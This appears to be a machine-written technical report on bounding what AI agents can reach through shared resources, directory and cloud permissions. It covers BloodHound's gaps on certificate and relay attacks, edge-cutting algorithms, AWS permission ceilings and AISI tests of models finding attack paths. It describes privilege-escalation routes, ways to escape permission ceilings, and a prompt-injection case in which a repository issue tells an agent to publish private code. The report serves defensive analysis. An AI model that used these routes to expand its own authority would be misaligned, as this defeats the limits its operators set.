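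When two agents, U and V, share a resource, the influence value is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. In Parisel's example, U writes wire transfers in the Finance department and also writes to an authorisation queue. V reads the queue, which is the shared resource, and a software release list in Engineering. Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, so the distance is 1/8, and a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75 raises it to 0.21875. This equals the example's threshold, so the graph gets an arrow. For a pair that spans two divisions, the same multiplier gives 1/2 × 1.75 = 0.875.

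An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything permitted to it or to any agent it can reach along the arrows. This definition is cautious because it treats influence over an agent as if it were full use of that agent's permissions. Parisel states that an arrow is not evidence that one agent can command another or that data has moved between them.

The proposal has not been tested in the field. Its only example is an invented company with ten agents and four arrows, and Parisel leaves the accuracy of the results and the choice of threshold to future work. The distances also depend on how the company draws its tree. In the example, Compliance is in the same division as Finance. Moving it to the other division would raise the distance between them from 1/8 to 1/2 without changing anyone's permissions.

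A more serious weakness is that, for agents that share a resource, the influence value leaves out what V can write. Suppose summary-agent can write only to the plans folder, while deploy-agent can read only that folder but can also change the company's live website. The only pair to compare is the folder with itself, at a distance of zero. Any threshold above zero therefore leaves out the arrow between them, even though this is the confused-deputy case, in which an agent with little authority writes what a powerful one reads. Parisel acknowledges that the distance doesn't distinguish reading from writing or deleting, and that the model may understate some risks.

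Setting the threshold to zero fixes this case, because every pair that meets the first condition then gets an arrow.

### When every influence counts

A threshold of zero creates the opposite problem. Suppose a company has 50 agents that can all read and edit the same internal wiki. Each can influence the other 49, which adds 2,450 arrows to the graph, and every agent's effective autonomy becomes everything that any of the 50 may do. If one of them also reads email from outside the company, anyone with an email address has a path to all of it.

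This may be a correct upper bound, but it is the same for an agent that formats meeting notes as for one that runs the payroll. It can't help the company decide which agent to worry about or whether a change has made things safer.

A practical compromise is to give each kind of influence its own edge type and run the search several times, starting with the strongest. For summary-agent and the live website, the results might be:

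| Edges in the search | Can summary-agent change the website? |
|---|---|
| Control of accounts, roles and code | No |
| Also editing another agent's instructions or tools | No |
| Also invoking another agent | No |
| Also writing what another agent reads | Yes, through deploy-agent |

The path exists only if deploy-agent acts on instructions it finds in the plans folder. The analyst can test directly whether it does, and until then should count the website as part of summary-agent's eventual authority.

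## Finding the paths the graph leaves out

When Lee logged off the ticket server, BloodHound stopped finding a path from ticket-agent to Domain Admins. Suppose an analyst ran that search in 2022, and the company's certificate server let every domain user request a certificate in somebody else's name. The agent could have requested one in Lee's name and signed in as Lee, whether or not Lee had a session open. BloodHound would still have reported no path, because it had no edge types for certificates until January 2024.

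Missed paths have several causes, and a check that catches one may do nothing about another:

| Cause | Example for ticket-agent | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published the technique | A flaw in certificate services, before Oliver Lyak found it in 2022 | No tool, though cautious assumptions may cover it |
| The tool doesn't model a published technique | Certificates in other people's names, in 2022 | Comparing the tool's edge types with published lists |
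| The collector couldn't read the data | A server that was switched off during collection | Counting the computers that responded |
| The model wrongly assumes that a condition blocks the step | A request needs approval, and the agent can approve requests | Checking who controls each condition |
| The authority is outside the analysed systems | A database password in a text file | Searching every file the agent can open |

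The last cause can give an intruder the easiest way in. *ADPathFinder*, the security firm NetSPI's introduction to its path-finding tool, opens with a typical penetration test in which the tester finds an application that still has the vendor's default password, file servers that accept anonymous logins, and a printer whose username and password are both "admin". A directory graph contains none of these weaknesses, nor any delegated grants that the collector skips, so the analyst has to add both by hand.

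### Allowing for unknown techniques

An analyst can catch some unpublished techniques by drawing arrows more broadly than the known techniques require. In July 2026, SpecterOps added arrows for a technique called ESC14, in which someone who can edit a particular field on an account links their own certificate to the account, then signs in as that account. The right to edit a group of fields called Public Information is enough, although the name sounds harmless. An analyst who already treated any right to edit an account as control of that account would have had the arrow before anyone modelled the technique. This rule produces more false positives, because it also counts the right to change somebody's phone number as control.

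This rule would not have caught the certificate in Lee's name, because the agent never edits Lee's account. To cover that case in advance, the analyst would have had to assume that anyone who can request a certificate controls the certificate server. In many companies every user can request one, so the graph would show a path from each of them to everything.

### The certificate-services gap

In *Certified Pre-Owned*, published on 17 June 2021, Schroeder and Christensen described eight ways to gain control of a domain through Microsoft's certificate service, which they numbered ESC1 to ESC8. ESC1 would have let ticket-agent sign in as Lee. Nearly every environment they had checked for such misconfigurations was vulnerable. They also released PSPKIAudit, a free program that checks for them.

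SpecterOps published this research and makes BloodHound, but took more than two years to add the matching edges. Its *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 1* (2024) attributes the delay to the complexity of the certificate service, since ESC1 alone depends on nine requirements. BloodHound also lacked the data, because SharpHound had traditionally read only one part of the directory and the certificate settings are in another. As Robbins points out, a low-privileged account can read most of what the ESC1 model needs.

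The first certificate edges came with version 5.4.0, which SpecterOps (2024) released on 4 January 2024 as an early-access feature that an administrator had to switch on. The release of 14 February, also described by SpecterOps (2024), made the feature available to all users. Later releases filled in more of the list:

| Date | What BloodHound gained | Days since the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2024 | ESC1 and GoldenCert (theft of the certificate server's signing key), early access | 931 |
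| 14 February 2024 | General availability, with ESC3 and variants of ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10 | 972 |
| 9 May 2024 | ESC13 | Not in the paper |
| By 3 April 2025 | ESC8, early access | At most 1,386 |
| 29 July 2026 | One variant of ESC14 | Not in the paper |
| 16 November 2026 | ESC11 and ESC16 | Not in the paper |

For 931 days (just over two and a half years), a BloodHound search could return no path even though any user in the company could become a domain administrator by a published method. BloodHound took up to three years and nine months to cover ESC8.

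Part of the problem was public even earlier. ESC6 is a setting on the certificate server that lets people add any name they like to a certificate request. SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 3* (2024) cites a 2016 post by the certificate company Keyfactor on the dangers of these added names. Counting from that post, the wait for the ESC6 edges was at least seven years.

BloodHound did not yet cover these certificate misconfigurations, but the industry knew about them. *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches, Oh My!* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2022) reported in November 2022 that many organisations and penetration testers had realised how widespread they were. Lyak had also made his own version of BloodHound with certificate support before the official one appeared. An analyst who ran PSPKIAudit alongside BloodHound in 2022 could have found the vulnerable certificate type and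 added the arrow by hand.

Schroeder and Christensen wrote in 2021 that they knew they had missed things. SpecterOps' *Certify Documentation*, the manual for a certificate-testing tool, now lists 16 escalation techniques, twice as many as their paper. A company that hasn't changed its settings could therefore have passed a complete check in 2021 but fail one today.

Updating BloodHound doesn't close such gaps if the analyst keeps an old version of SharpHound, its data collector. The ESC14 edges need SharpHound 2.14.0, and according to SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026), ESC11 and ESC16 need version 2.18.0.

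### Relay attacks and management software

NTLM is an older sign-in protocol that many Windows networks still accept alongside Kerberos. In a *relay attack*, the intruder gets a computer to start signing in to a machine the intruder controls, then passes the exchange on to a server, which treats the intruder as that computer. In *The Renaissance of NTLM Relay Attacks*, Shamir (2025) calls this long-standing technique the easiest way to compromise computers in a domain today.

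BloodHound had no relay edges until SpecterOps added the first in version 7.1.0, as early access. In version 7.2.0, SpecterOps added an edge for relay to the certificate server (ESC8). SpecterOps' *2025-04-03 Release Notes (v7.2.1)* (2025) show that this edge existed by that date.

These edges matter for agents because they start from Authenticated Users, which includes every account that can sign in to the domain. The simplest kind requires that the target server accept unsigned connections and that another computer have administrator rights on it. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) reports that Tier Zero computers are often vulnerable to relay attacks. Where they are, adding the relay edges would change the result for ticket-agent from no path to a very short one.

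The August 2025 report also listed relay through Microsoft's SQL Server and through Kerberos as planned additions, along with several management products. Whoever controls a management product can usually control the computers it manages, so a missing edge there can hide many paths. Their status has changed since then:

| Product | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration Manager (Windows computers) | Design finished | Separate collector since January 2026 |
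| Jamf (Apple devices) | Research under way | Collector since April 2026 |
| Intune (Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices) | Design finished | No support in the published highlights |
| Ping Identity (single sign-on) | Research under way | No support in the published highlights |

Researchers have discovered more than 30 attack techniques for Configuration Manager in the past several years, according to SpecterOps' *Introducing ConfigManBearPig, a BloodHound OpenGraph Collector for SCCM* (2026). The collector it introduces is a script that the analyst runs separately before uploading the results. *ConfigManBearPig 2.0* (Thompson, 2026) announced a second version in August. SpecterOps released the Jamf collector together with ones for GitHub and Okta.

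The entries for Intune and Ping Identity are based on the release highlights that SpecterOps (2026) published between January and November 2026. Someone else may have written a collector for either product. An analyst whose company uses Intune should ask who administers it and add arrows from those people to the devices.

When SpecterOps added an edge type connecting Active Directory accounts to their copies in Entra ID, it found that environments with no mapped path to Domain Admin "suddenly had many", though it doesn't say how many environments this affected. The accounts were already linked, but the graph had treated the two directories as separate.

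### Conditions that don't block the step

BloodHound draws an ESC1 edge only if nobody has to approve the certificate request. Schroeder and Christensen point out that anyone with the separate right to approve pending requests on the certificate server can bypass this protection. If a company lets ticket-agent approve routine certificate requests, and the agent can also submit a request for a certificate in Lee's name, it can approve its own request. A rule that treats required approval as a block would miss this path.

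Sometimes the collector reads a copy of a setting instead of the one the server enforces. The certificate server keeps the list of people who may request certificates in its own registry, and the directory holds a second copy. Changes to the directory copy don't reach the server, so if an administrator removes Domain Users from that copy, the server still accepts their requests. SharpHound tries to read both and uses the registry version when it can, but if it can read only the directory, the graph will wrongly show that those users can't request certificates.

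Resetting an account's password may also leave an agent with access. Schroeder and Christensen note that a certificate remains usable after the user's password changes, until the certificate expires. If an agent obtained a certificate for its account last month and it hasn't expired, the agent can still use it after a password reset today.

Robbins's example of GoldenCert involves a different mistake, which is to model the wrong object. The directory contains an entry for the certificate server, and an analyst might assume that full control of the entry gives control of the server. But the signing key, which can produce a trusted certificate for anyone, is on the computer that runs the service. The model therefore needs a node for that computer:

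ticket-agent → *AdminTo* → certificate server's computer → *GoldenCert* → domain

If the graph left out the computer, it would miss everyone who reaches the key by administering that computer. Drawing the arrow from the directory entry instead would add people who can't reach the key.

With *HasSession* edges, BloodHound treats an unreadable condition more cautiously. Windows login tokens have their own permissions, but a program can read these only on the computer itself, and SharpHound collects data remotely. BloodHound therefore assumes that the permissions won't stop an intruder who controls the computer.

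### Paths that nobody can follow

The opposite error occurs when the model leaves out a condition that blocks a step. BloodHound draws edges such as *AdminTo* and *CanRDP* (the right to log on to a computer remotely) without taking firewall rules into account. If the ticket server accepts remote administration only from one office network and ticket-agent runs elsewhere, the graph will show a path through the server that the agent can't follow from there.

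Robbins defends these edges as an informed assumption. After several years of work in hundreds of corporate networks, BloodHound's designers judged that companies seldom separate their internal networks well enough to stop such logins. Even the detailed ESC1 model ignores firewalls and denials and assumes that the certificate server is online.

He argues that modellers should base such choices on careful study of real environments and leave out uncommon details. This advice is harder to apply to AI agents, which companies often run in containers or separate cloud networks where blocked connections may be normal. A graph based on experience of office networks could then contain many paths that the agent can't use.

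*State of Attack Path Management* describes meticulous work to keep all false positives out of the graph, which is hard to reconcile with what Robbins wrote in the same month. Two earlier corrections also show that the graph had contained false positives. BloodHound used to draw a path through every trust relationship between domains, even where the trust let a user sign in but not control anything. It now distinguishes the two cases. SpecterOps (2024) responded to complaints about *CanRDP* edges in companies that use Citrix, a remote desktop product. Citrix can restrict remote logins to members of a special group, a restriction BloodHound hadn't modelled. Administrators can now have BloodHound take that group into account.

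Such paths can stay in the graph if it is meant to give an upper bound on the agent's authority. Before removing one because a firewall blocks it, an analyst should check whether the agent can change the firewall's rules or reach another computer inside the permitted network. If it can do either, the path belongs in the graph.

### Testing coverage

The most direct test is to create a known path and see whether the whole process finds it. To test a password-reset edge, the analyst can create two accounts with no other permissions and give one the right to reset the other's password. After the next collection, a search from the first account should reach the second. Unlike adding a path to a synthetic graph, this also tests the collector. Planting a path in each part of the network will show where the collector fails.

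ESC1 isn't safe to plant in this way, because a certificate type with this mistake lets anyone who can use it act as any user in the *forest*, a group of connected domains. The analyst should test it in an isolated copy of the system. If the test includes all 16 certificate techniques and finds 11, the analyst has to check the other five by other means. The test doesn't cover any technique outside those 16.

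Past penetration tests provide paths that the analyst didn't choose. For every step the testers took, the analyst checks whether the graph has a matching arrow. *State of Attack Path Management* describes a test in which the target was an online application for backups. The company had deliberately kept the application's credentials out of Active Directory and required multifactor authentication. The testers began with an ordinary user account:

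| Step | Would BloodHound's standard graph have included it in August 2025? |
|---|---|
| Get a certificate in the name of a Configuration Manager administrator | Yes, through ESC1 |
| Use that administrator's rights to reach the workstation of an administrator of the application | No, Configuration Manager was still planned |
| Take over the application | No, its accounts were separate |

A search that treated the application as the target would therefore have found nothing, even though its first step was in the graph.

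Testers' findings are also incomplete. Testers usually stop once they reach their goal, and many use BloodHound to get there, so their findings share some of its gaps. The most informative findings come from reading files, trying default passwords or inspecting a product directly.

### Estimating what two tools both missed

Comparing the results of two independent tools can give a rough idea of how many paths remain undiscovered. Suppose each tool reports the dangerous settings it finds, and the analyst counts each setting as one path. Tool A finds 40, tool B finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different paths.

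Tool B found 24 of A's 40 paths, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all paths, its 30 must be 60% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50,

and about four paths escaped both tools. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the missed paths anywhere between none and about nine.

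The estimate assumes that A finding a path makes B no more or less likely to find it. In practice, both tools tend to find the easy paths and miss the hard ones. If the true total were 70 and the tools were independent, they would be expected to have about 17 paths in common (40 × 30 ÷ 70). The overlap in easy paths could raise that to 24 and lower the estimate to 50. Together, the tools would then have missed 24 paths, but the estimate would imply only four.

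Shared blind spots are worse because they don't affect the calculation. If another 20 paths run through Intune and neither tool models Intune, neither the lists nor the estimate changes. ADPathFinder, for example, searches data from SharpHound and other BloodHound collectors, so it can show an analyst paths that are hard to find in BloodHound, but not paths that depend on data those collectors didn't read. If two programs that rely on the same collectors both found the same 40 paths, the formula would give a total of 40 and none missed.

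False reports make the estimate too high. If a firewall blocked five of the paths that only tool A found, the estimated total would fall from 50 to about 44. The estimate would also be far too high if one tool covered only the directory and the other only the cloud, because they would find almost no paths in common. The analyst should therefore confirm the paths first and compare only the part of the system that both tools cover. For most companies the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The 16 paths that only A found and the six that only B found are usually more useful than the total, because they show what each tool misses.

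### What a published miss rate says about a company

A tool's miss rate depends on the mix of paths in the test. Suppose a tool finds every path through groups and logins but none through certificates. It misses 10% of the paths in a test set where 10 of 100 use certificates, but 60% in a company where 30 of 50 do. TAC's designers measured miss rates for three AWS scanners on configurations they chose, so those rates can't be applied directly to a company's own account.

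These miss rates are still useful. A tool that missed known paths in a fair test can miss them elsewhere, and if the researchers report results by path type, the analyst can see which types need another check. Comparing tools on the same tasks can also help the analyst choose between them. But a miss rate of zero shows only that the tool found all the known paths in that test.

A miss rate is also not the chance that a clean result is wrong. That depends on how common paths were to begin with. Suppose a tool overlooks 20% of the companies that have a path, and never reports one that doesn't exist:

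| Share of similar companies that have a path | Chance that a path exists despite a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 64% |

In the last row, 90 of 100 companies have a path, and the tool misses it in 18 of them. It also gives a clean result to the ten companies without a path, so 18 of its 28 clean results are wrong. This case is close to what Schroeder and Christensen found with certificate services in 2021, when nearly every environment they examined was vulnerable.

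## Cutting paths and setting limits that hold over any number of steps

An analyst who finds a path from an agent's account to Tier Zero can break it by removing one edge, for instance by taking the account out of a group. But the graph may contain thousands of other paths, and people need some of the edges for their work. Administrators have to check each removal, so they want to find the few that break the most paths.

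### Why choosing the edges is hard

A standard algorithm can quickly find the smallest set of edges whose removal separates the agent from the target, known as a *minimum cut*. The problem gets hard when the minimum cut is larger than the number of edges administrators have time to remove. If they can remove only ten, for example, they have to choose the ten whose removal hinders an attacker most.

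*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a game in which the defender removes up to *b* edges and the attacker, who can see which ones are gone, takes the shortest remaining path. It assumes that each step fails 5% of the time, so a path of *x* steps succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ. The defender tries to minimise this probability, averaged over the accounts where an attacker might start.

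The value of removing one edge can depend on which others the defender removes. Suppose three agents belong to Support Tools, the group administers two servers, and Lee, the domain administrator, has to stay logged on to both. The company has time for two changes:

| Changes | Agents that can still reach Lee's account | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Take two agents out of the group | 1 of 3 | 29% |
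| Remove the group's rights over both servers | None | 0% |

A *greedy* program, which makes the most useful single change at each step, picks the worse option. Removing only the group's rights over SERVER-1 achieves nothing, because every agent can still use SERVER-2, so the program removes agents from the group one at a time.

Ranked lists can mislead in a similar way. According to Ngo, a patent suggests that BloodHound Enterprise scores an edge by how many principals could use it to reach Tier Zero. Such a score would correctly put the two server edges above the group memberships, but an administrator who fixed only the top item would gain nothing.

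Earlier researchers had proved the problem NP-hard for a single starting account. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) proves that a closely related version, in which the attacker picks the best starting account, stays NP-hard even if every attack path is short.

### Using the shape of a directory

Real directories are easier than the worst case because they resemble trees. Companies tend to organise them by department, with only a few exceptions connecting the branches. In a generated graph with 500 computers, the 2021 paper counted 12 nodes with more than one outgoing edge that an attacker could use, and none with more than three. At each of these nodes, the attacker can take one of at most three routes or give up, so there are at most 4¹², or about 17 million, combinations of choices. For each one, a program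 can work out which edges the defender would have to remove to make that combination the attacker's best.

The 2022 method first shrinks the graph. On a stretch of path where the attacker has no choices to make, the defender never needs to remove more than one edge. The best edge to remove is the removable one nearest the target, because cutting it also stops anyone who joins the stretch partway. The method can then replace each stretch with a single edge.

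For a stretch from *u* to *v*, let *c* be the chance of getting through it if nobody cuts it, and let *B* be 1 if the defender cuts it and 0 otherwise. If *r* is the attacker's chance of reaching the target from a given node, then

*r*ᵤ ≥ *c* × *r*ᵥ − *B*

When *B* is 1, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the stretch no longer helps the attacker. A solver chooses the values of *B* that minimize the attacker's best chance, subject to their sum being at most *b*.

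Guo and colleagues tested this on three generated graphs, using only group memberships, administrator rights and logins as edges. They assumed that steps through a login fail 20% of the time and other steps 5%. Attackers could choose among 20 starting accounts far from Domain Admins. The table gives their average chance of success over ten trials:

| Nodes | Edges | 5 removals, greedy | 5 removals, optimal | 10 removals, greedy | 10 removals, optimal |
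|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,015 | 12,775 | 44.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% |
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 52.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% |

The solver took a tenth of a second or less on a desktop computer. Another exact method from the same paper, which uses a more general measure of how tree-like a graph is, took more than four hours on the largest graph with five removals. On two of the graphs, the greedy program's second five removals brought no improvement.

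The percentages depend on failure rates that the researchers chose. They are useful to a company that wants to make attacks less likely, but they don't bound what an agent could do, because an agent that fails can try again. An attack that works 12% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. The company has to cut every path to bound the agent's authority.

### When an administrator has to agree

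Ngo studies how to cut every path when the program has no list of the edges the company can spare. The program proposes a whole path, the administrator picks one edge on it to remove, and this repeats until no path remains. An earlier method proposed single edges, which the administrator could refuse, so a cautious administrator might leave some paths open. In 512 simulated runs on one generated graph, with at most ten proposals each, the path method cut every path in 504 runs and the earlier method in 96.

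Ngo also used a graph from an anonymous organisation, with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 edges. Its minimum cut had only eight edges, but the six methods tested needed 18.5 to 18.8 proposals on average when the limit was 30. An administrator who picks a convenient edge often picks one outside the minimum cut. Fewer than 20 decisions for more than a million edges is encouraging, but Ngo simulated the administrator with a probability formula and had to guess which tier many computers belonged to.

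The method works only if the company can give up at least one edge on every path. Where it can't, Ngo suggests placing decoys, such as a fake computer that raises an alarm when someone uses it. A decoy may catch an agent on the path, but the path still exists, so the upper bound on the agent's authority stays the same. Ngo also found that the best plan for one snapshot performs poorly once people log on and off. If Lee logs on to a third server next week, the company needs another cut.

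Even a complete cut covers only the paths in the graph. In 2022 it would have missed ticket-agent's route through certificates.

### Permission ceilings

A *permission ceiling* caps what a principal can do, regardless of what other policies grant it. An agent that attaches an administrator policy to its own role gains nothing beyond the role's ceiling. The ceiling applies however the agent attached the policy, so nobody has to find the path in advance.

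Each of AWS's ceilings covers only part of what an agent might use:

| Ceiling | What it caps | What the agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Switch into a role that has no boundary |
| Service control policy | Users and roles in an organisation's accounts, except its management account | Use a credential for the management account or for an account outside the organisation |
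| Resource control policy | Access to the organisation's own resources | Copy data it can already read to somebody else's bucket |
| Session policy | One set of temporary credentials | Request new credentials for the same role without the policy |

A boundary also doesn't limit access that a bucket's policy grants to a named session of the role, as described earlier. None of the four ceilings restricts what an agent does with a GitHub or Jira token. Anyone who can edit or remove a ceiling can escape it, so the agent must not have permission to do either.

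In the case of the classified bucket, dept2/Admin created a new role, which then deleted the bucket's policy. A boundary on dept2/Admin wouldn't have limited that role. The company could have let dept2/Admin create only roles that carry the same boundary, and barred it from removing boundaries. Or it could have used a service control policy, which also applies to roles created later, to stop everyone except the security team from deleting or replacing the bucket's policy.

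### An argument for chains of any length

With the right ceiling, an analyst can prove that no sequence of requests reaches the target, without searching through sequences. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that stays true whatever the agent does. A *state* here means the policies and the code as they stand, together with the credentials that the agent holds. The analyst chooses a condition and shows three things:

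1. **Start:** the condition is true now.
2. **Exclusion:** whenever the condition is true, the agent cannot read the target.
3. **Preservation:** whenever the condition is true, it is still true after any single request that the agent is allowed to make.

The rest follows by ordinary induction, which is the simplest case of k-induction. The condition is true now, so it is true after one request, then after two, and so on. The agent can't read the target while the condition is true, so it can never read the target.

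All three parts concern single requests, so a solver can do much of the checking. But preservation has to hold in every state where the condition is true, including states that don't exist yet, so checking it only against today's policies can give the wrong answer.

In the classified bucket example, the condition "no role that the attacker controls can read the files" is true at the start, and no single request that dept2/Admin can make from there would change that. Creating a role, for example, gives nobody access to the files. An analyst who checked only those first requests would wrongly conclude that the files are safe. The condition is still true after the attacker has created the new role, given it every S3 permission and switched into it. From that state, one request deletes the bucket's policy and makes the files readable, so preservation fails.

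### A role that passes

Suppose a company's agent summarises sales figures using a role called sales-agent. The role's permissions boundary allows two kinds of request: reading files in the bucket "sales" and writing files to the bucket "summaries". Call this set of requests *F*. The target is the bucket "payroll".

The analyst picks this condition: the agent holds credentials only for sales-agent, and AWS allows sales-agent only requests in *F*.

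| Part of the proof | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Does any policy now allow sales-agent a request outside *F*? | No |
| Start | Does the agent hold any other credential? | No, according to the inventory |
| Exclusion | Does *F* include reading payroll? | No |
| Preservation | Does *F* include changing a policy, a group or a ceiling? | No |
| Preservation | Does *F* include switching roles or issuing credentials? | No |
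| Preservation | Does *F* include changing code that runs under another identity? | No, if nothing runs the files in summaries |

The preservation questions are about *F* rather than today's policies. *F* is the same in every state the condition permits, so the answers hold in all of those states.

A solver can't determine everything in the table. If a file in the sales bucket contains a password, the agent can gain a credential by reading it. If a nightly job runs scripts from the summaries bucket, or another agent follows instructions it finds there, then writing a file to that bucket can change what another identity does. Someone has to check who writes to the sales bucket and what reads from the summaries bucket.

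The proof also covers only the agent's own requests. If an administrator later attaches a broader policy to sales-agent, the boundary would normally keep the role within *F*, unless someone edits the boundary or uses the session exception.

This is still much less work than listing every technique an attacker might use, because an analyst checking sales-agent has only two kinds of request to examine. An unpublished technique could invalidate the proof only if it used one of those two or bypassed AWS's checks.

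### One more permission

The company now wants better-looking summaries, so it lets sales-agent edit a small program called format-summary and extends the boundary to allow this. The program runs every night under a role called export, which can read and write every bucket in the account.

A single-request check still finds that sales-agent can't read payroll, but the preservation part of the proof fails because *F* now includes changing code that runs under another identity. The agent could change the program to copy the payroll files for it, as with the nightly maintenance script.

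The analyst can try to repair the proof by widening the condition to include everything export may do. But export can read payroll, so exclusion fails instead. If the company limits export to the sales and summaries buckets, the wider condition passes.

Repeatedly widening the condition until no request leads outside it amounts to the reachability search from the earlier sections. Designing a role whose requests clearly cannot lead outside the initial condition saves work because the analyst can stop at once.

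### Limits on combinations

The proof for sales-agent doesn't rule out harmful combinations of permitted steps, such as reading the sales figures and emailing them to an outsider. For this case, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose the invariant that no session may combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things outside. A separate program, the issuer, enforces this while handing out temporary permissions within limits that the agent's owner sets. The issuer counts everything the agent has held since the session began, so the agent can't get around the rule by giving a permission back.

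In the worked example, an agent summarises the issues in a public code repository, and one issue contains a malicious instruction to publish the user's private code. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories, but the issuer refuses its request to propose a change to the public one. After the read permissions lapse, the agent repeats the request, and the issuer still refuses because the agent may retain what it read.

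The guarantee holds however the model behaves, but only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. A token in a forgotten configuration file would violate it. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception. So far this is a design with an illustrative simulation, and checking an actual issuer in every reachable state is future work.

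### Credentials for one task at a time

Another way to limit an agent is to give it only the permissions its current task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much access this removes and how much legitimate work it stops. The study used 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments, with each task labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a language model with 355 million parameters, small by current standards, on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions from the task description, and tested it on the other 100.

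The measure of risk adds up the permissions that a task doesn't get, counting the most dangerous ones three times and the least dangerous once:

| What limits the permissions | Share of the risk removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every task gets all 15 | 0% | 0% |
| A fixed ceiling for each department | 27.9% | 2% |
| The model's prediction | 84.2% | 21% |
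| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The measure gives strict systems inflated scores because it also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and reach a set level of precision. No setting met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission in its standard setting, but granted more permissions that tasks didn't need.

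The 84.4% describes ordinary tasks, but the 27.9% is the relevant figure for an upper bound, because the model reads the task description and, as Noyan acknowledges, will grant too much if an attacker can alter that text. An agent that works through many tasks may also eventually use most of its department's permissions, even if it never holds them all at once. If it can keep data from one task to the next, its eventual authority is close to the department's ceiling.

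Sending the refused tasks to a person may not help much either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. An analyst should therefore count whatever the user can approve as part of the agent's eventual authority.

Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. They changed nothing while the model was working, because its predictions never contained a forbidden pair. With the model out of the way, they had to act on the department ceilings instead:

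| Department | Reduction in the ceiling's risk | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| The other three | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair. The rules removed it anyway, because the department's ceiling also contained the other. Noyan suggests waiting until the agent has used one permission and then refusing the other, which should let these tasks run. Nobody has measured that version, since the study involved no live agent.

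## How far AI agents can find and use the paths that exist

A company that can't cut every path may be inclined to leave the long, awkward ones for later, because finding one used to take an expert days and most employees never look. Unused permissions are very common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis that found cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows.

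If AI agents can search for paths with little effort, systems lose the protection that came from paths being hard to find. Attack-graph programs had already removed some of the difficulty, since BloodHound quickly finds any path made of steps it models. But experts still had to spot the steps that no tool models, and to carry out a whole path on a real system, where requests fail and settings differ from the documentation.

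### Five steps for under £150

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried this on its own research platform, which runs on AWS. As AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains, its staff spent two weeks attacking a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences as the live one but no real data. They assumed an attacker with the access of an ordinary researcher, who wanted to reach other researchers' data. They used three methods:

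| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A coding agent reviews the source code | The most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit |
| An agent works alone in the staging copy | Found a five-step path to other users' data |
| A security researcher directs a model and approves each action | Found the same underlying flaw |

The path let an ordinary user reach other people's work without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow it once they had it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably miss it. One model found it using under £150 in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens.

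These prices leave out the engineers' time. Reviewing source code looked like the cheapest method at first but took the most human work, because only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered. An attacker would have less checking to do, since trying a path shows whether it works.

AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, or whether a conventional scanner would have found the path. It describes the flaw only as a mistake in how the environment was isolated, so it is hard to tell whether a permission graph would have included it. The path's length is still notable, because five-step paths were rare in Shevrin and Margalit's results.

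### Thirty-two steps across a simulated network

AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, a model made by Anthropic became the first to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added further results in May:

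| Model | Month of AISI's result | Attempts that finished all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None, with an average of 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |

The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had got stuck. With only ten attempts, chance could explain much of the gap between three successes and six. The results also depend on the token limit, since the models were still making progress when they reached the 100 million tokens AISI allowed per attempt.

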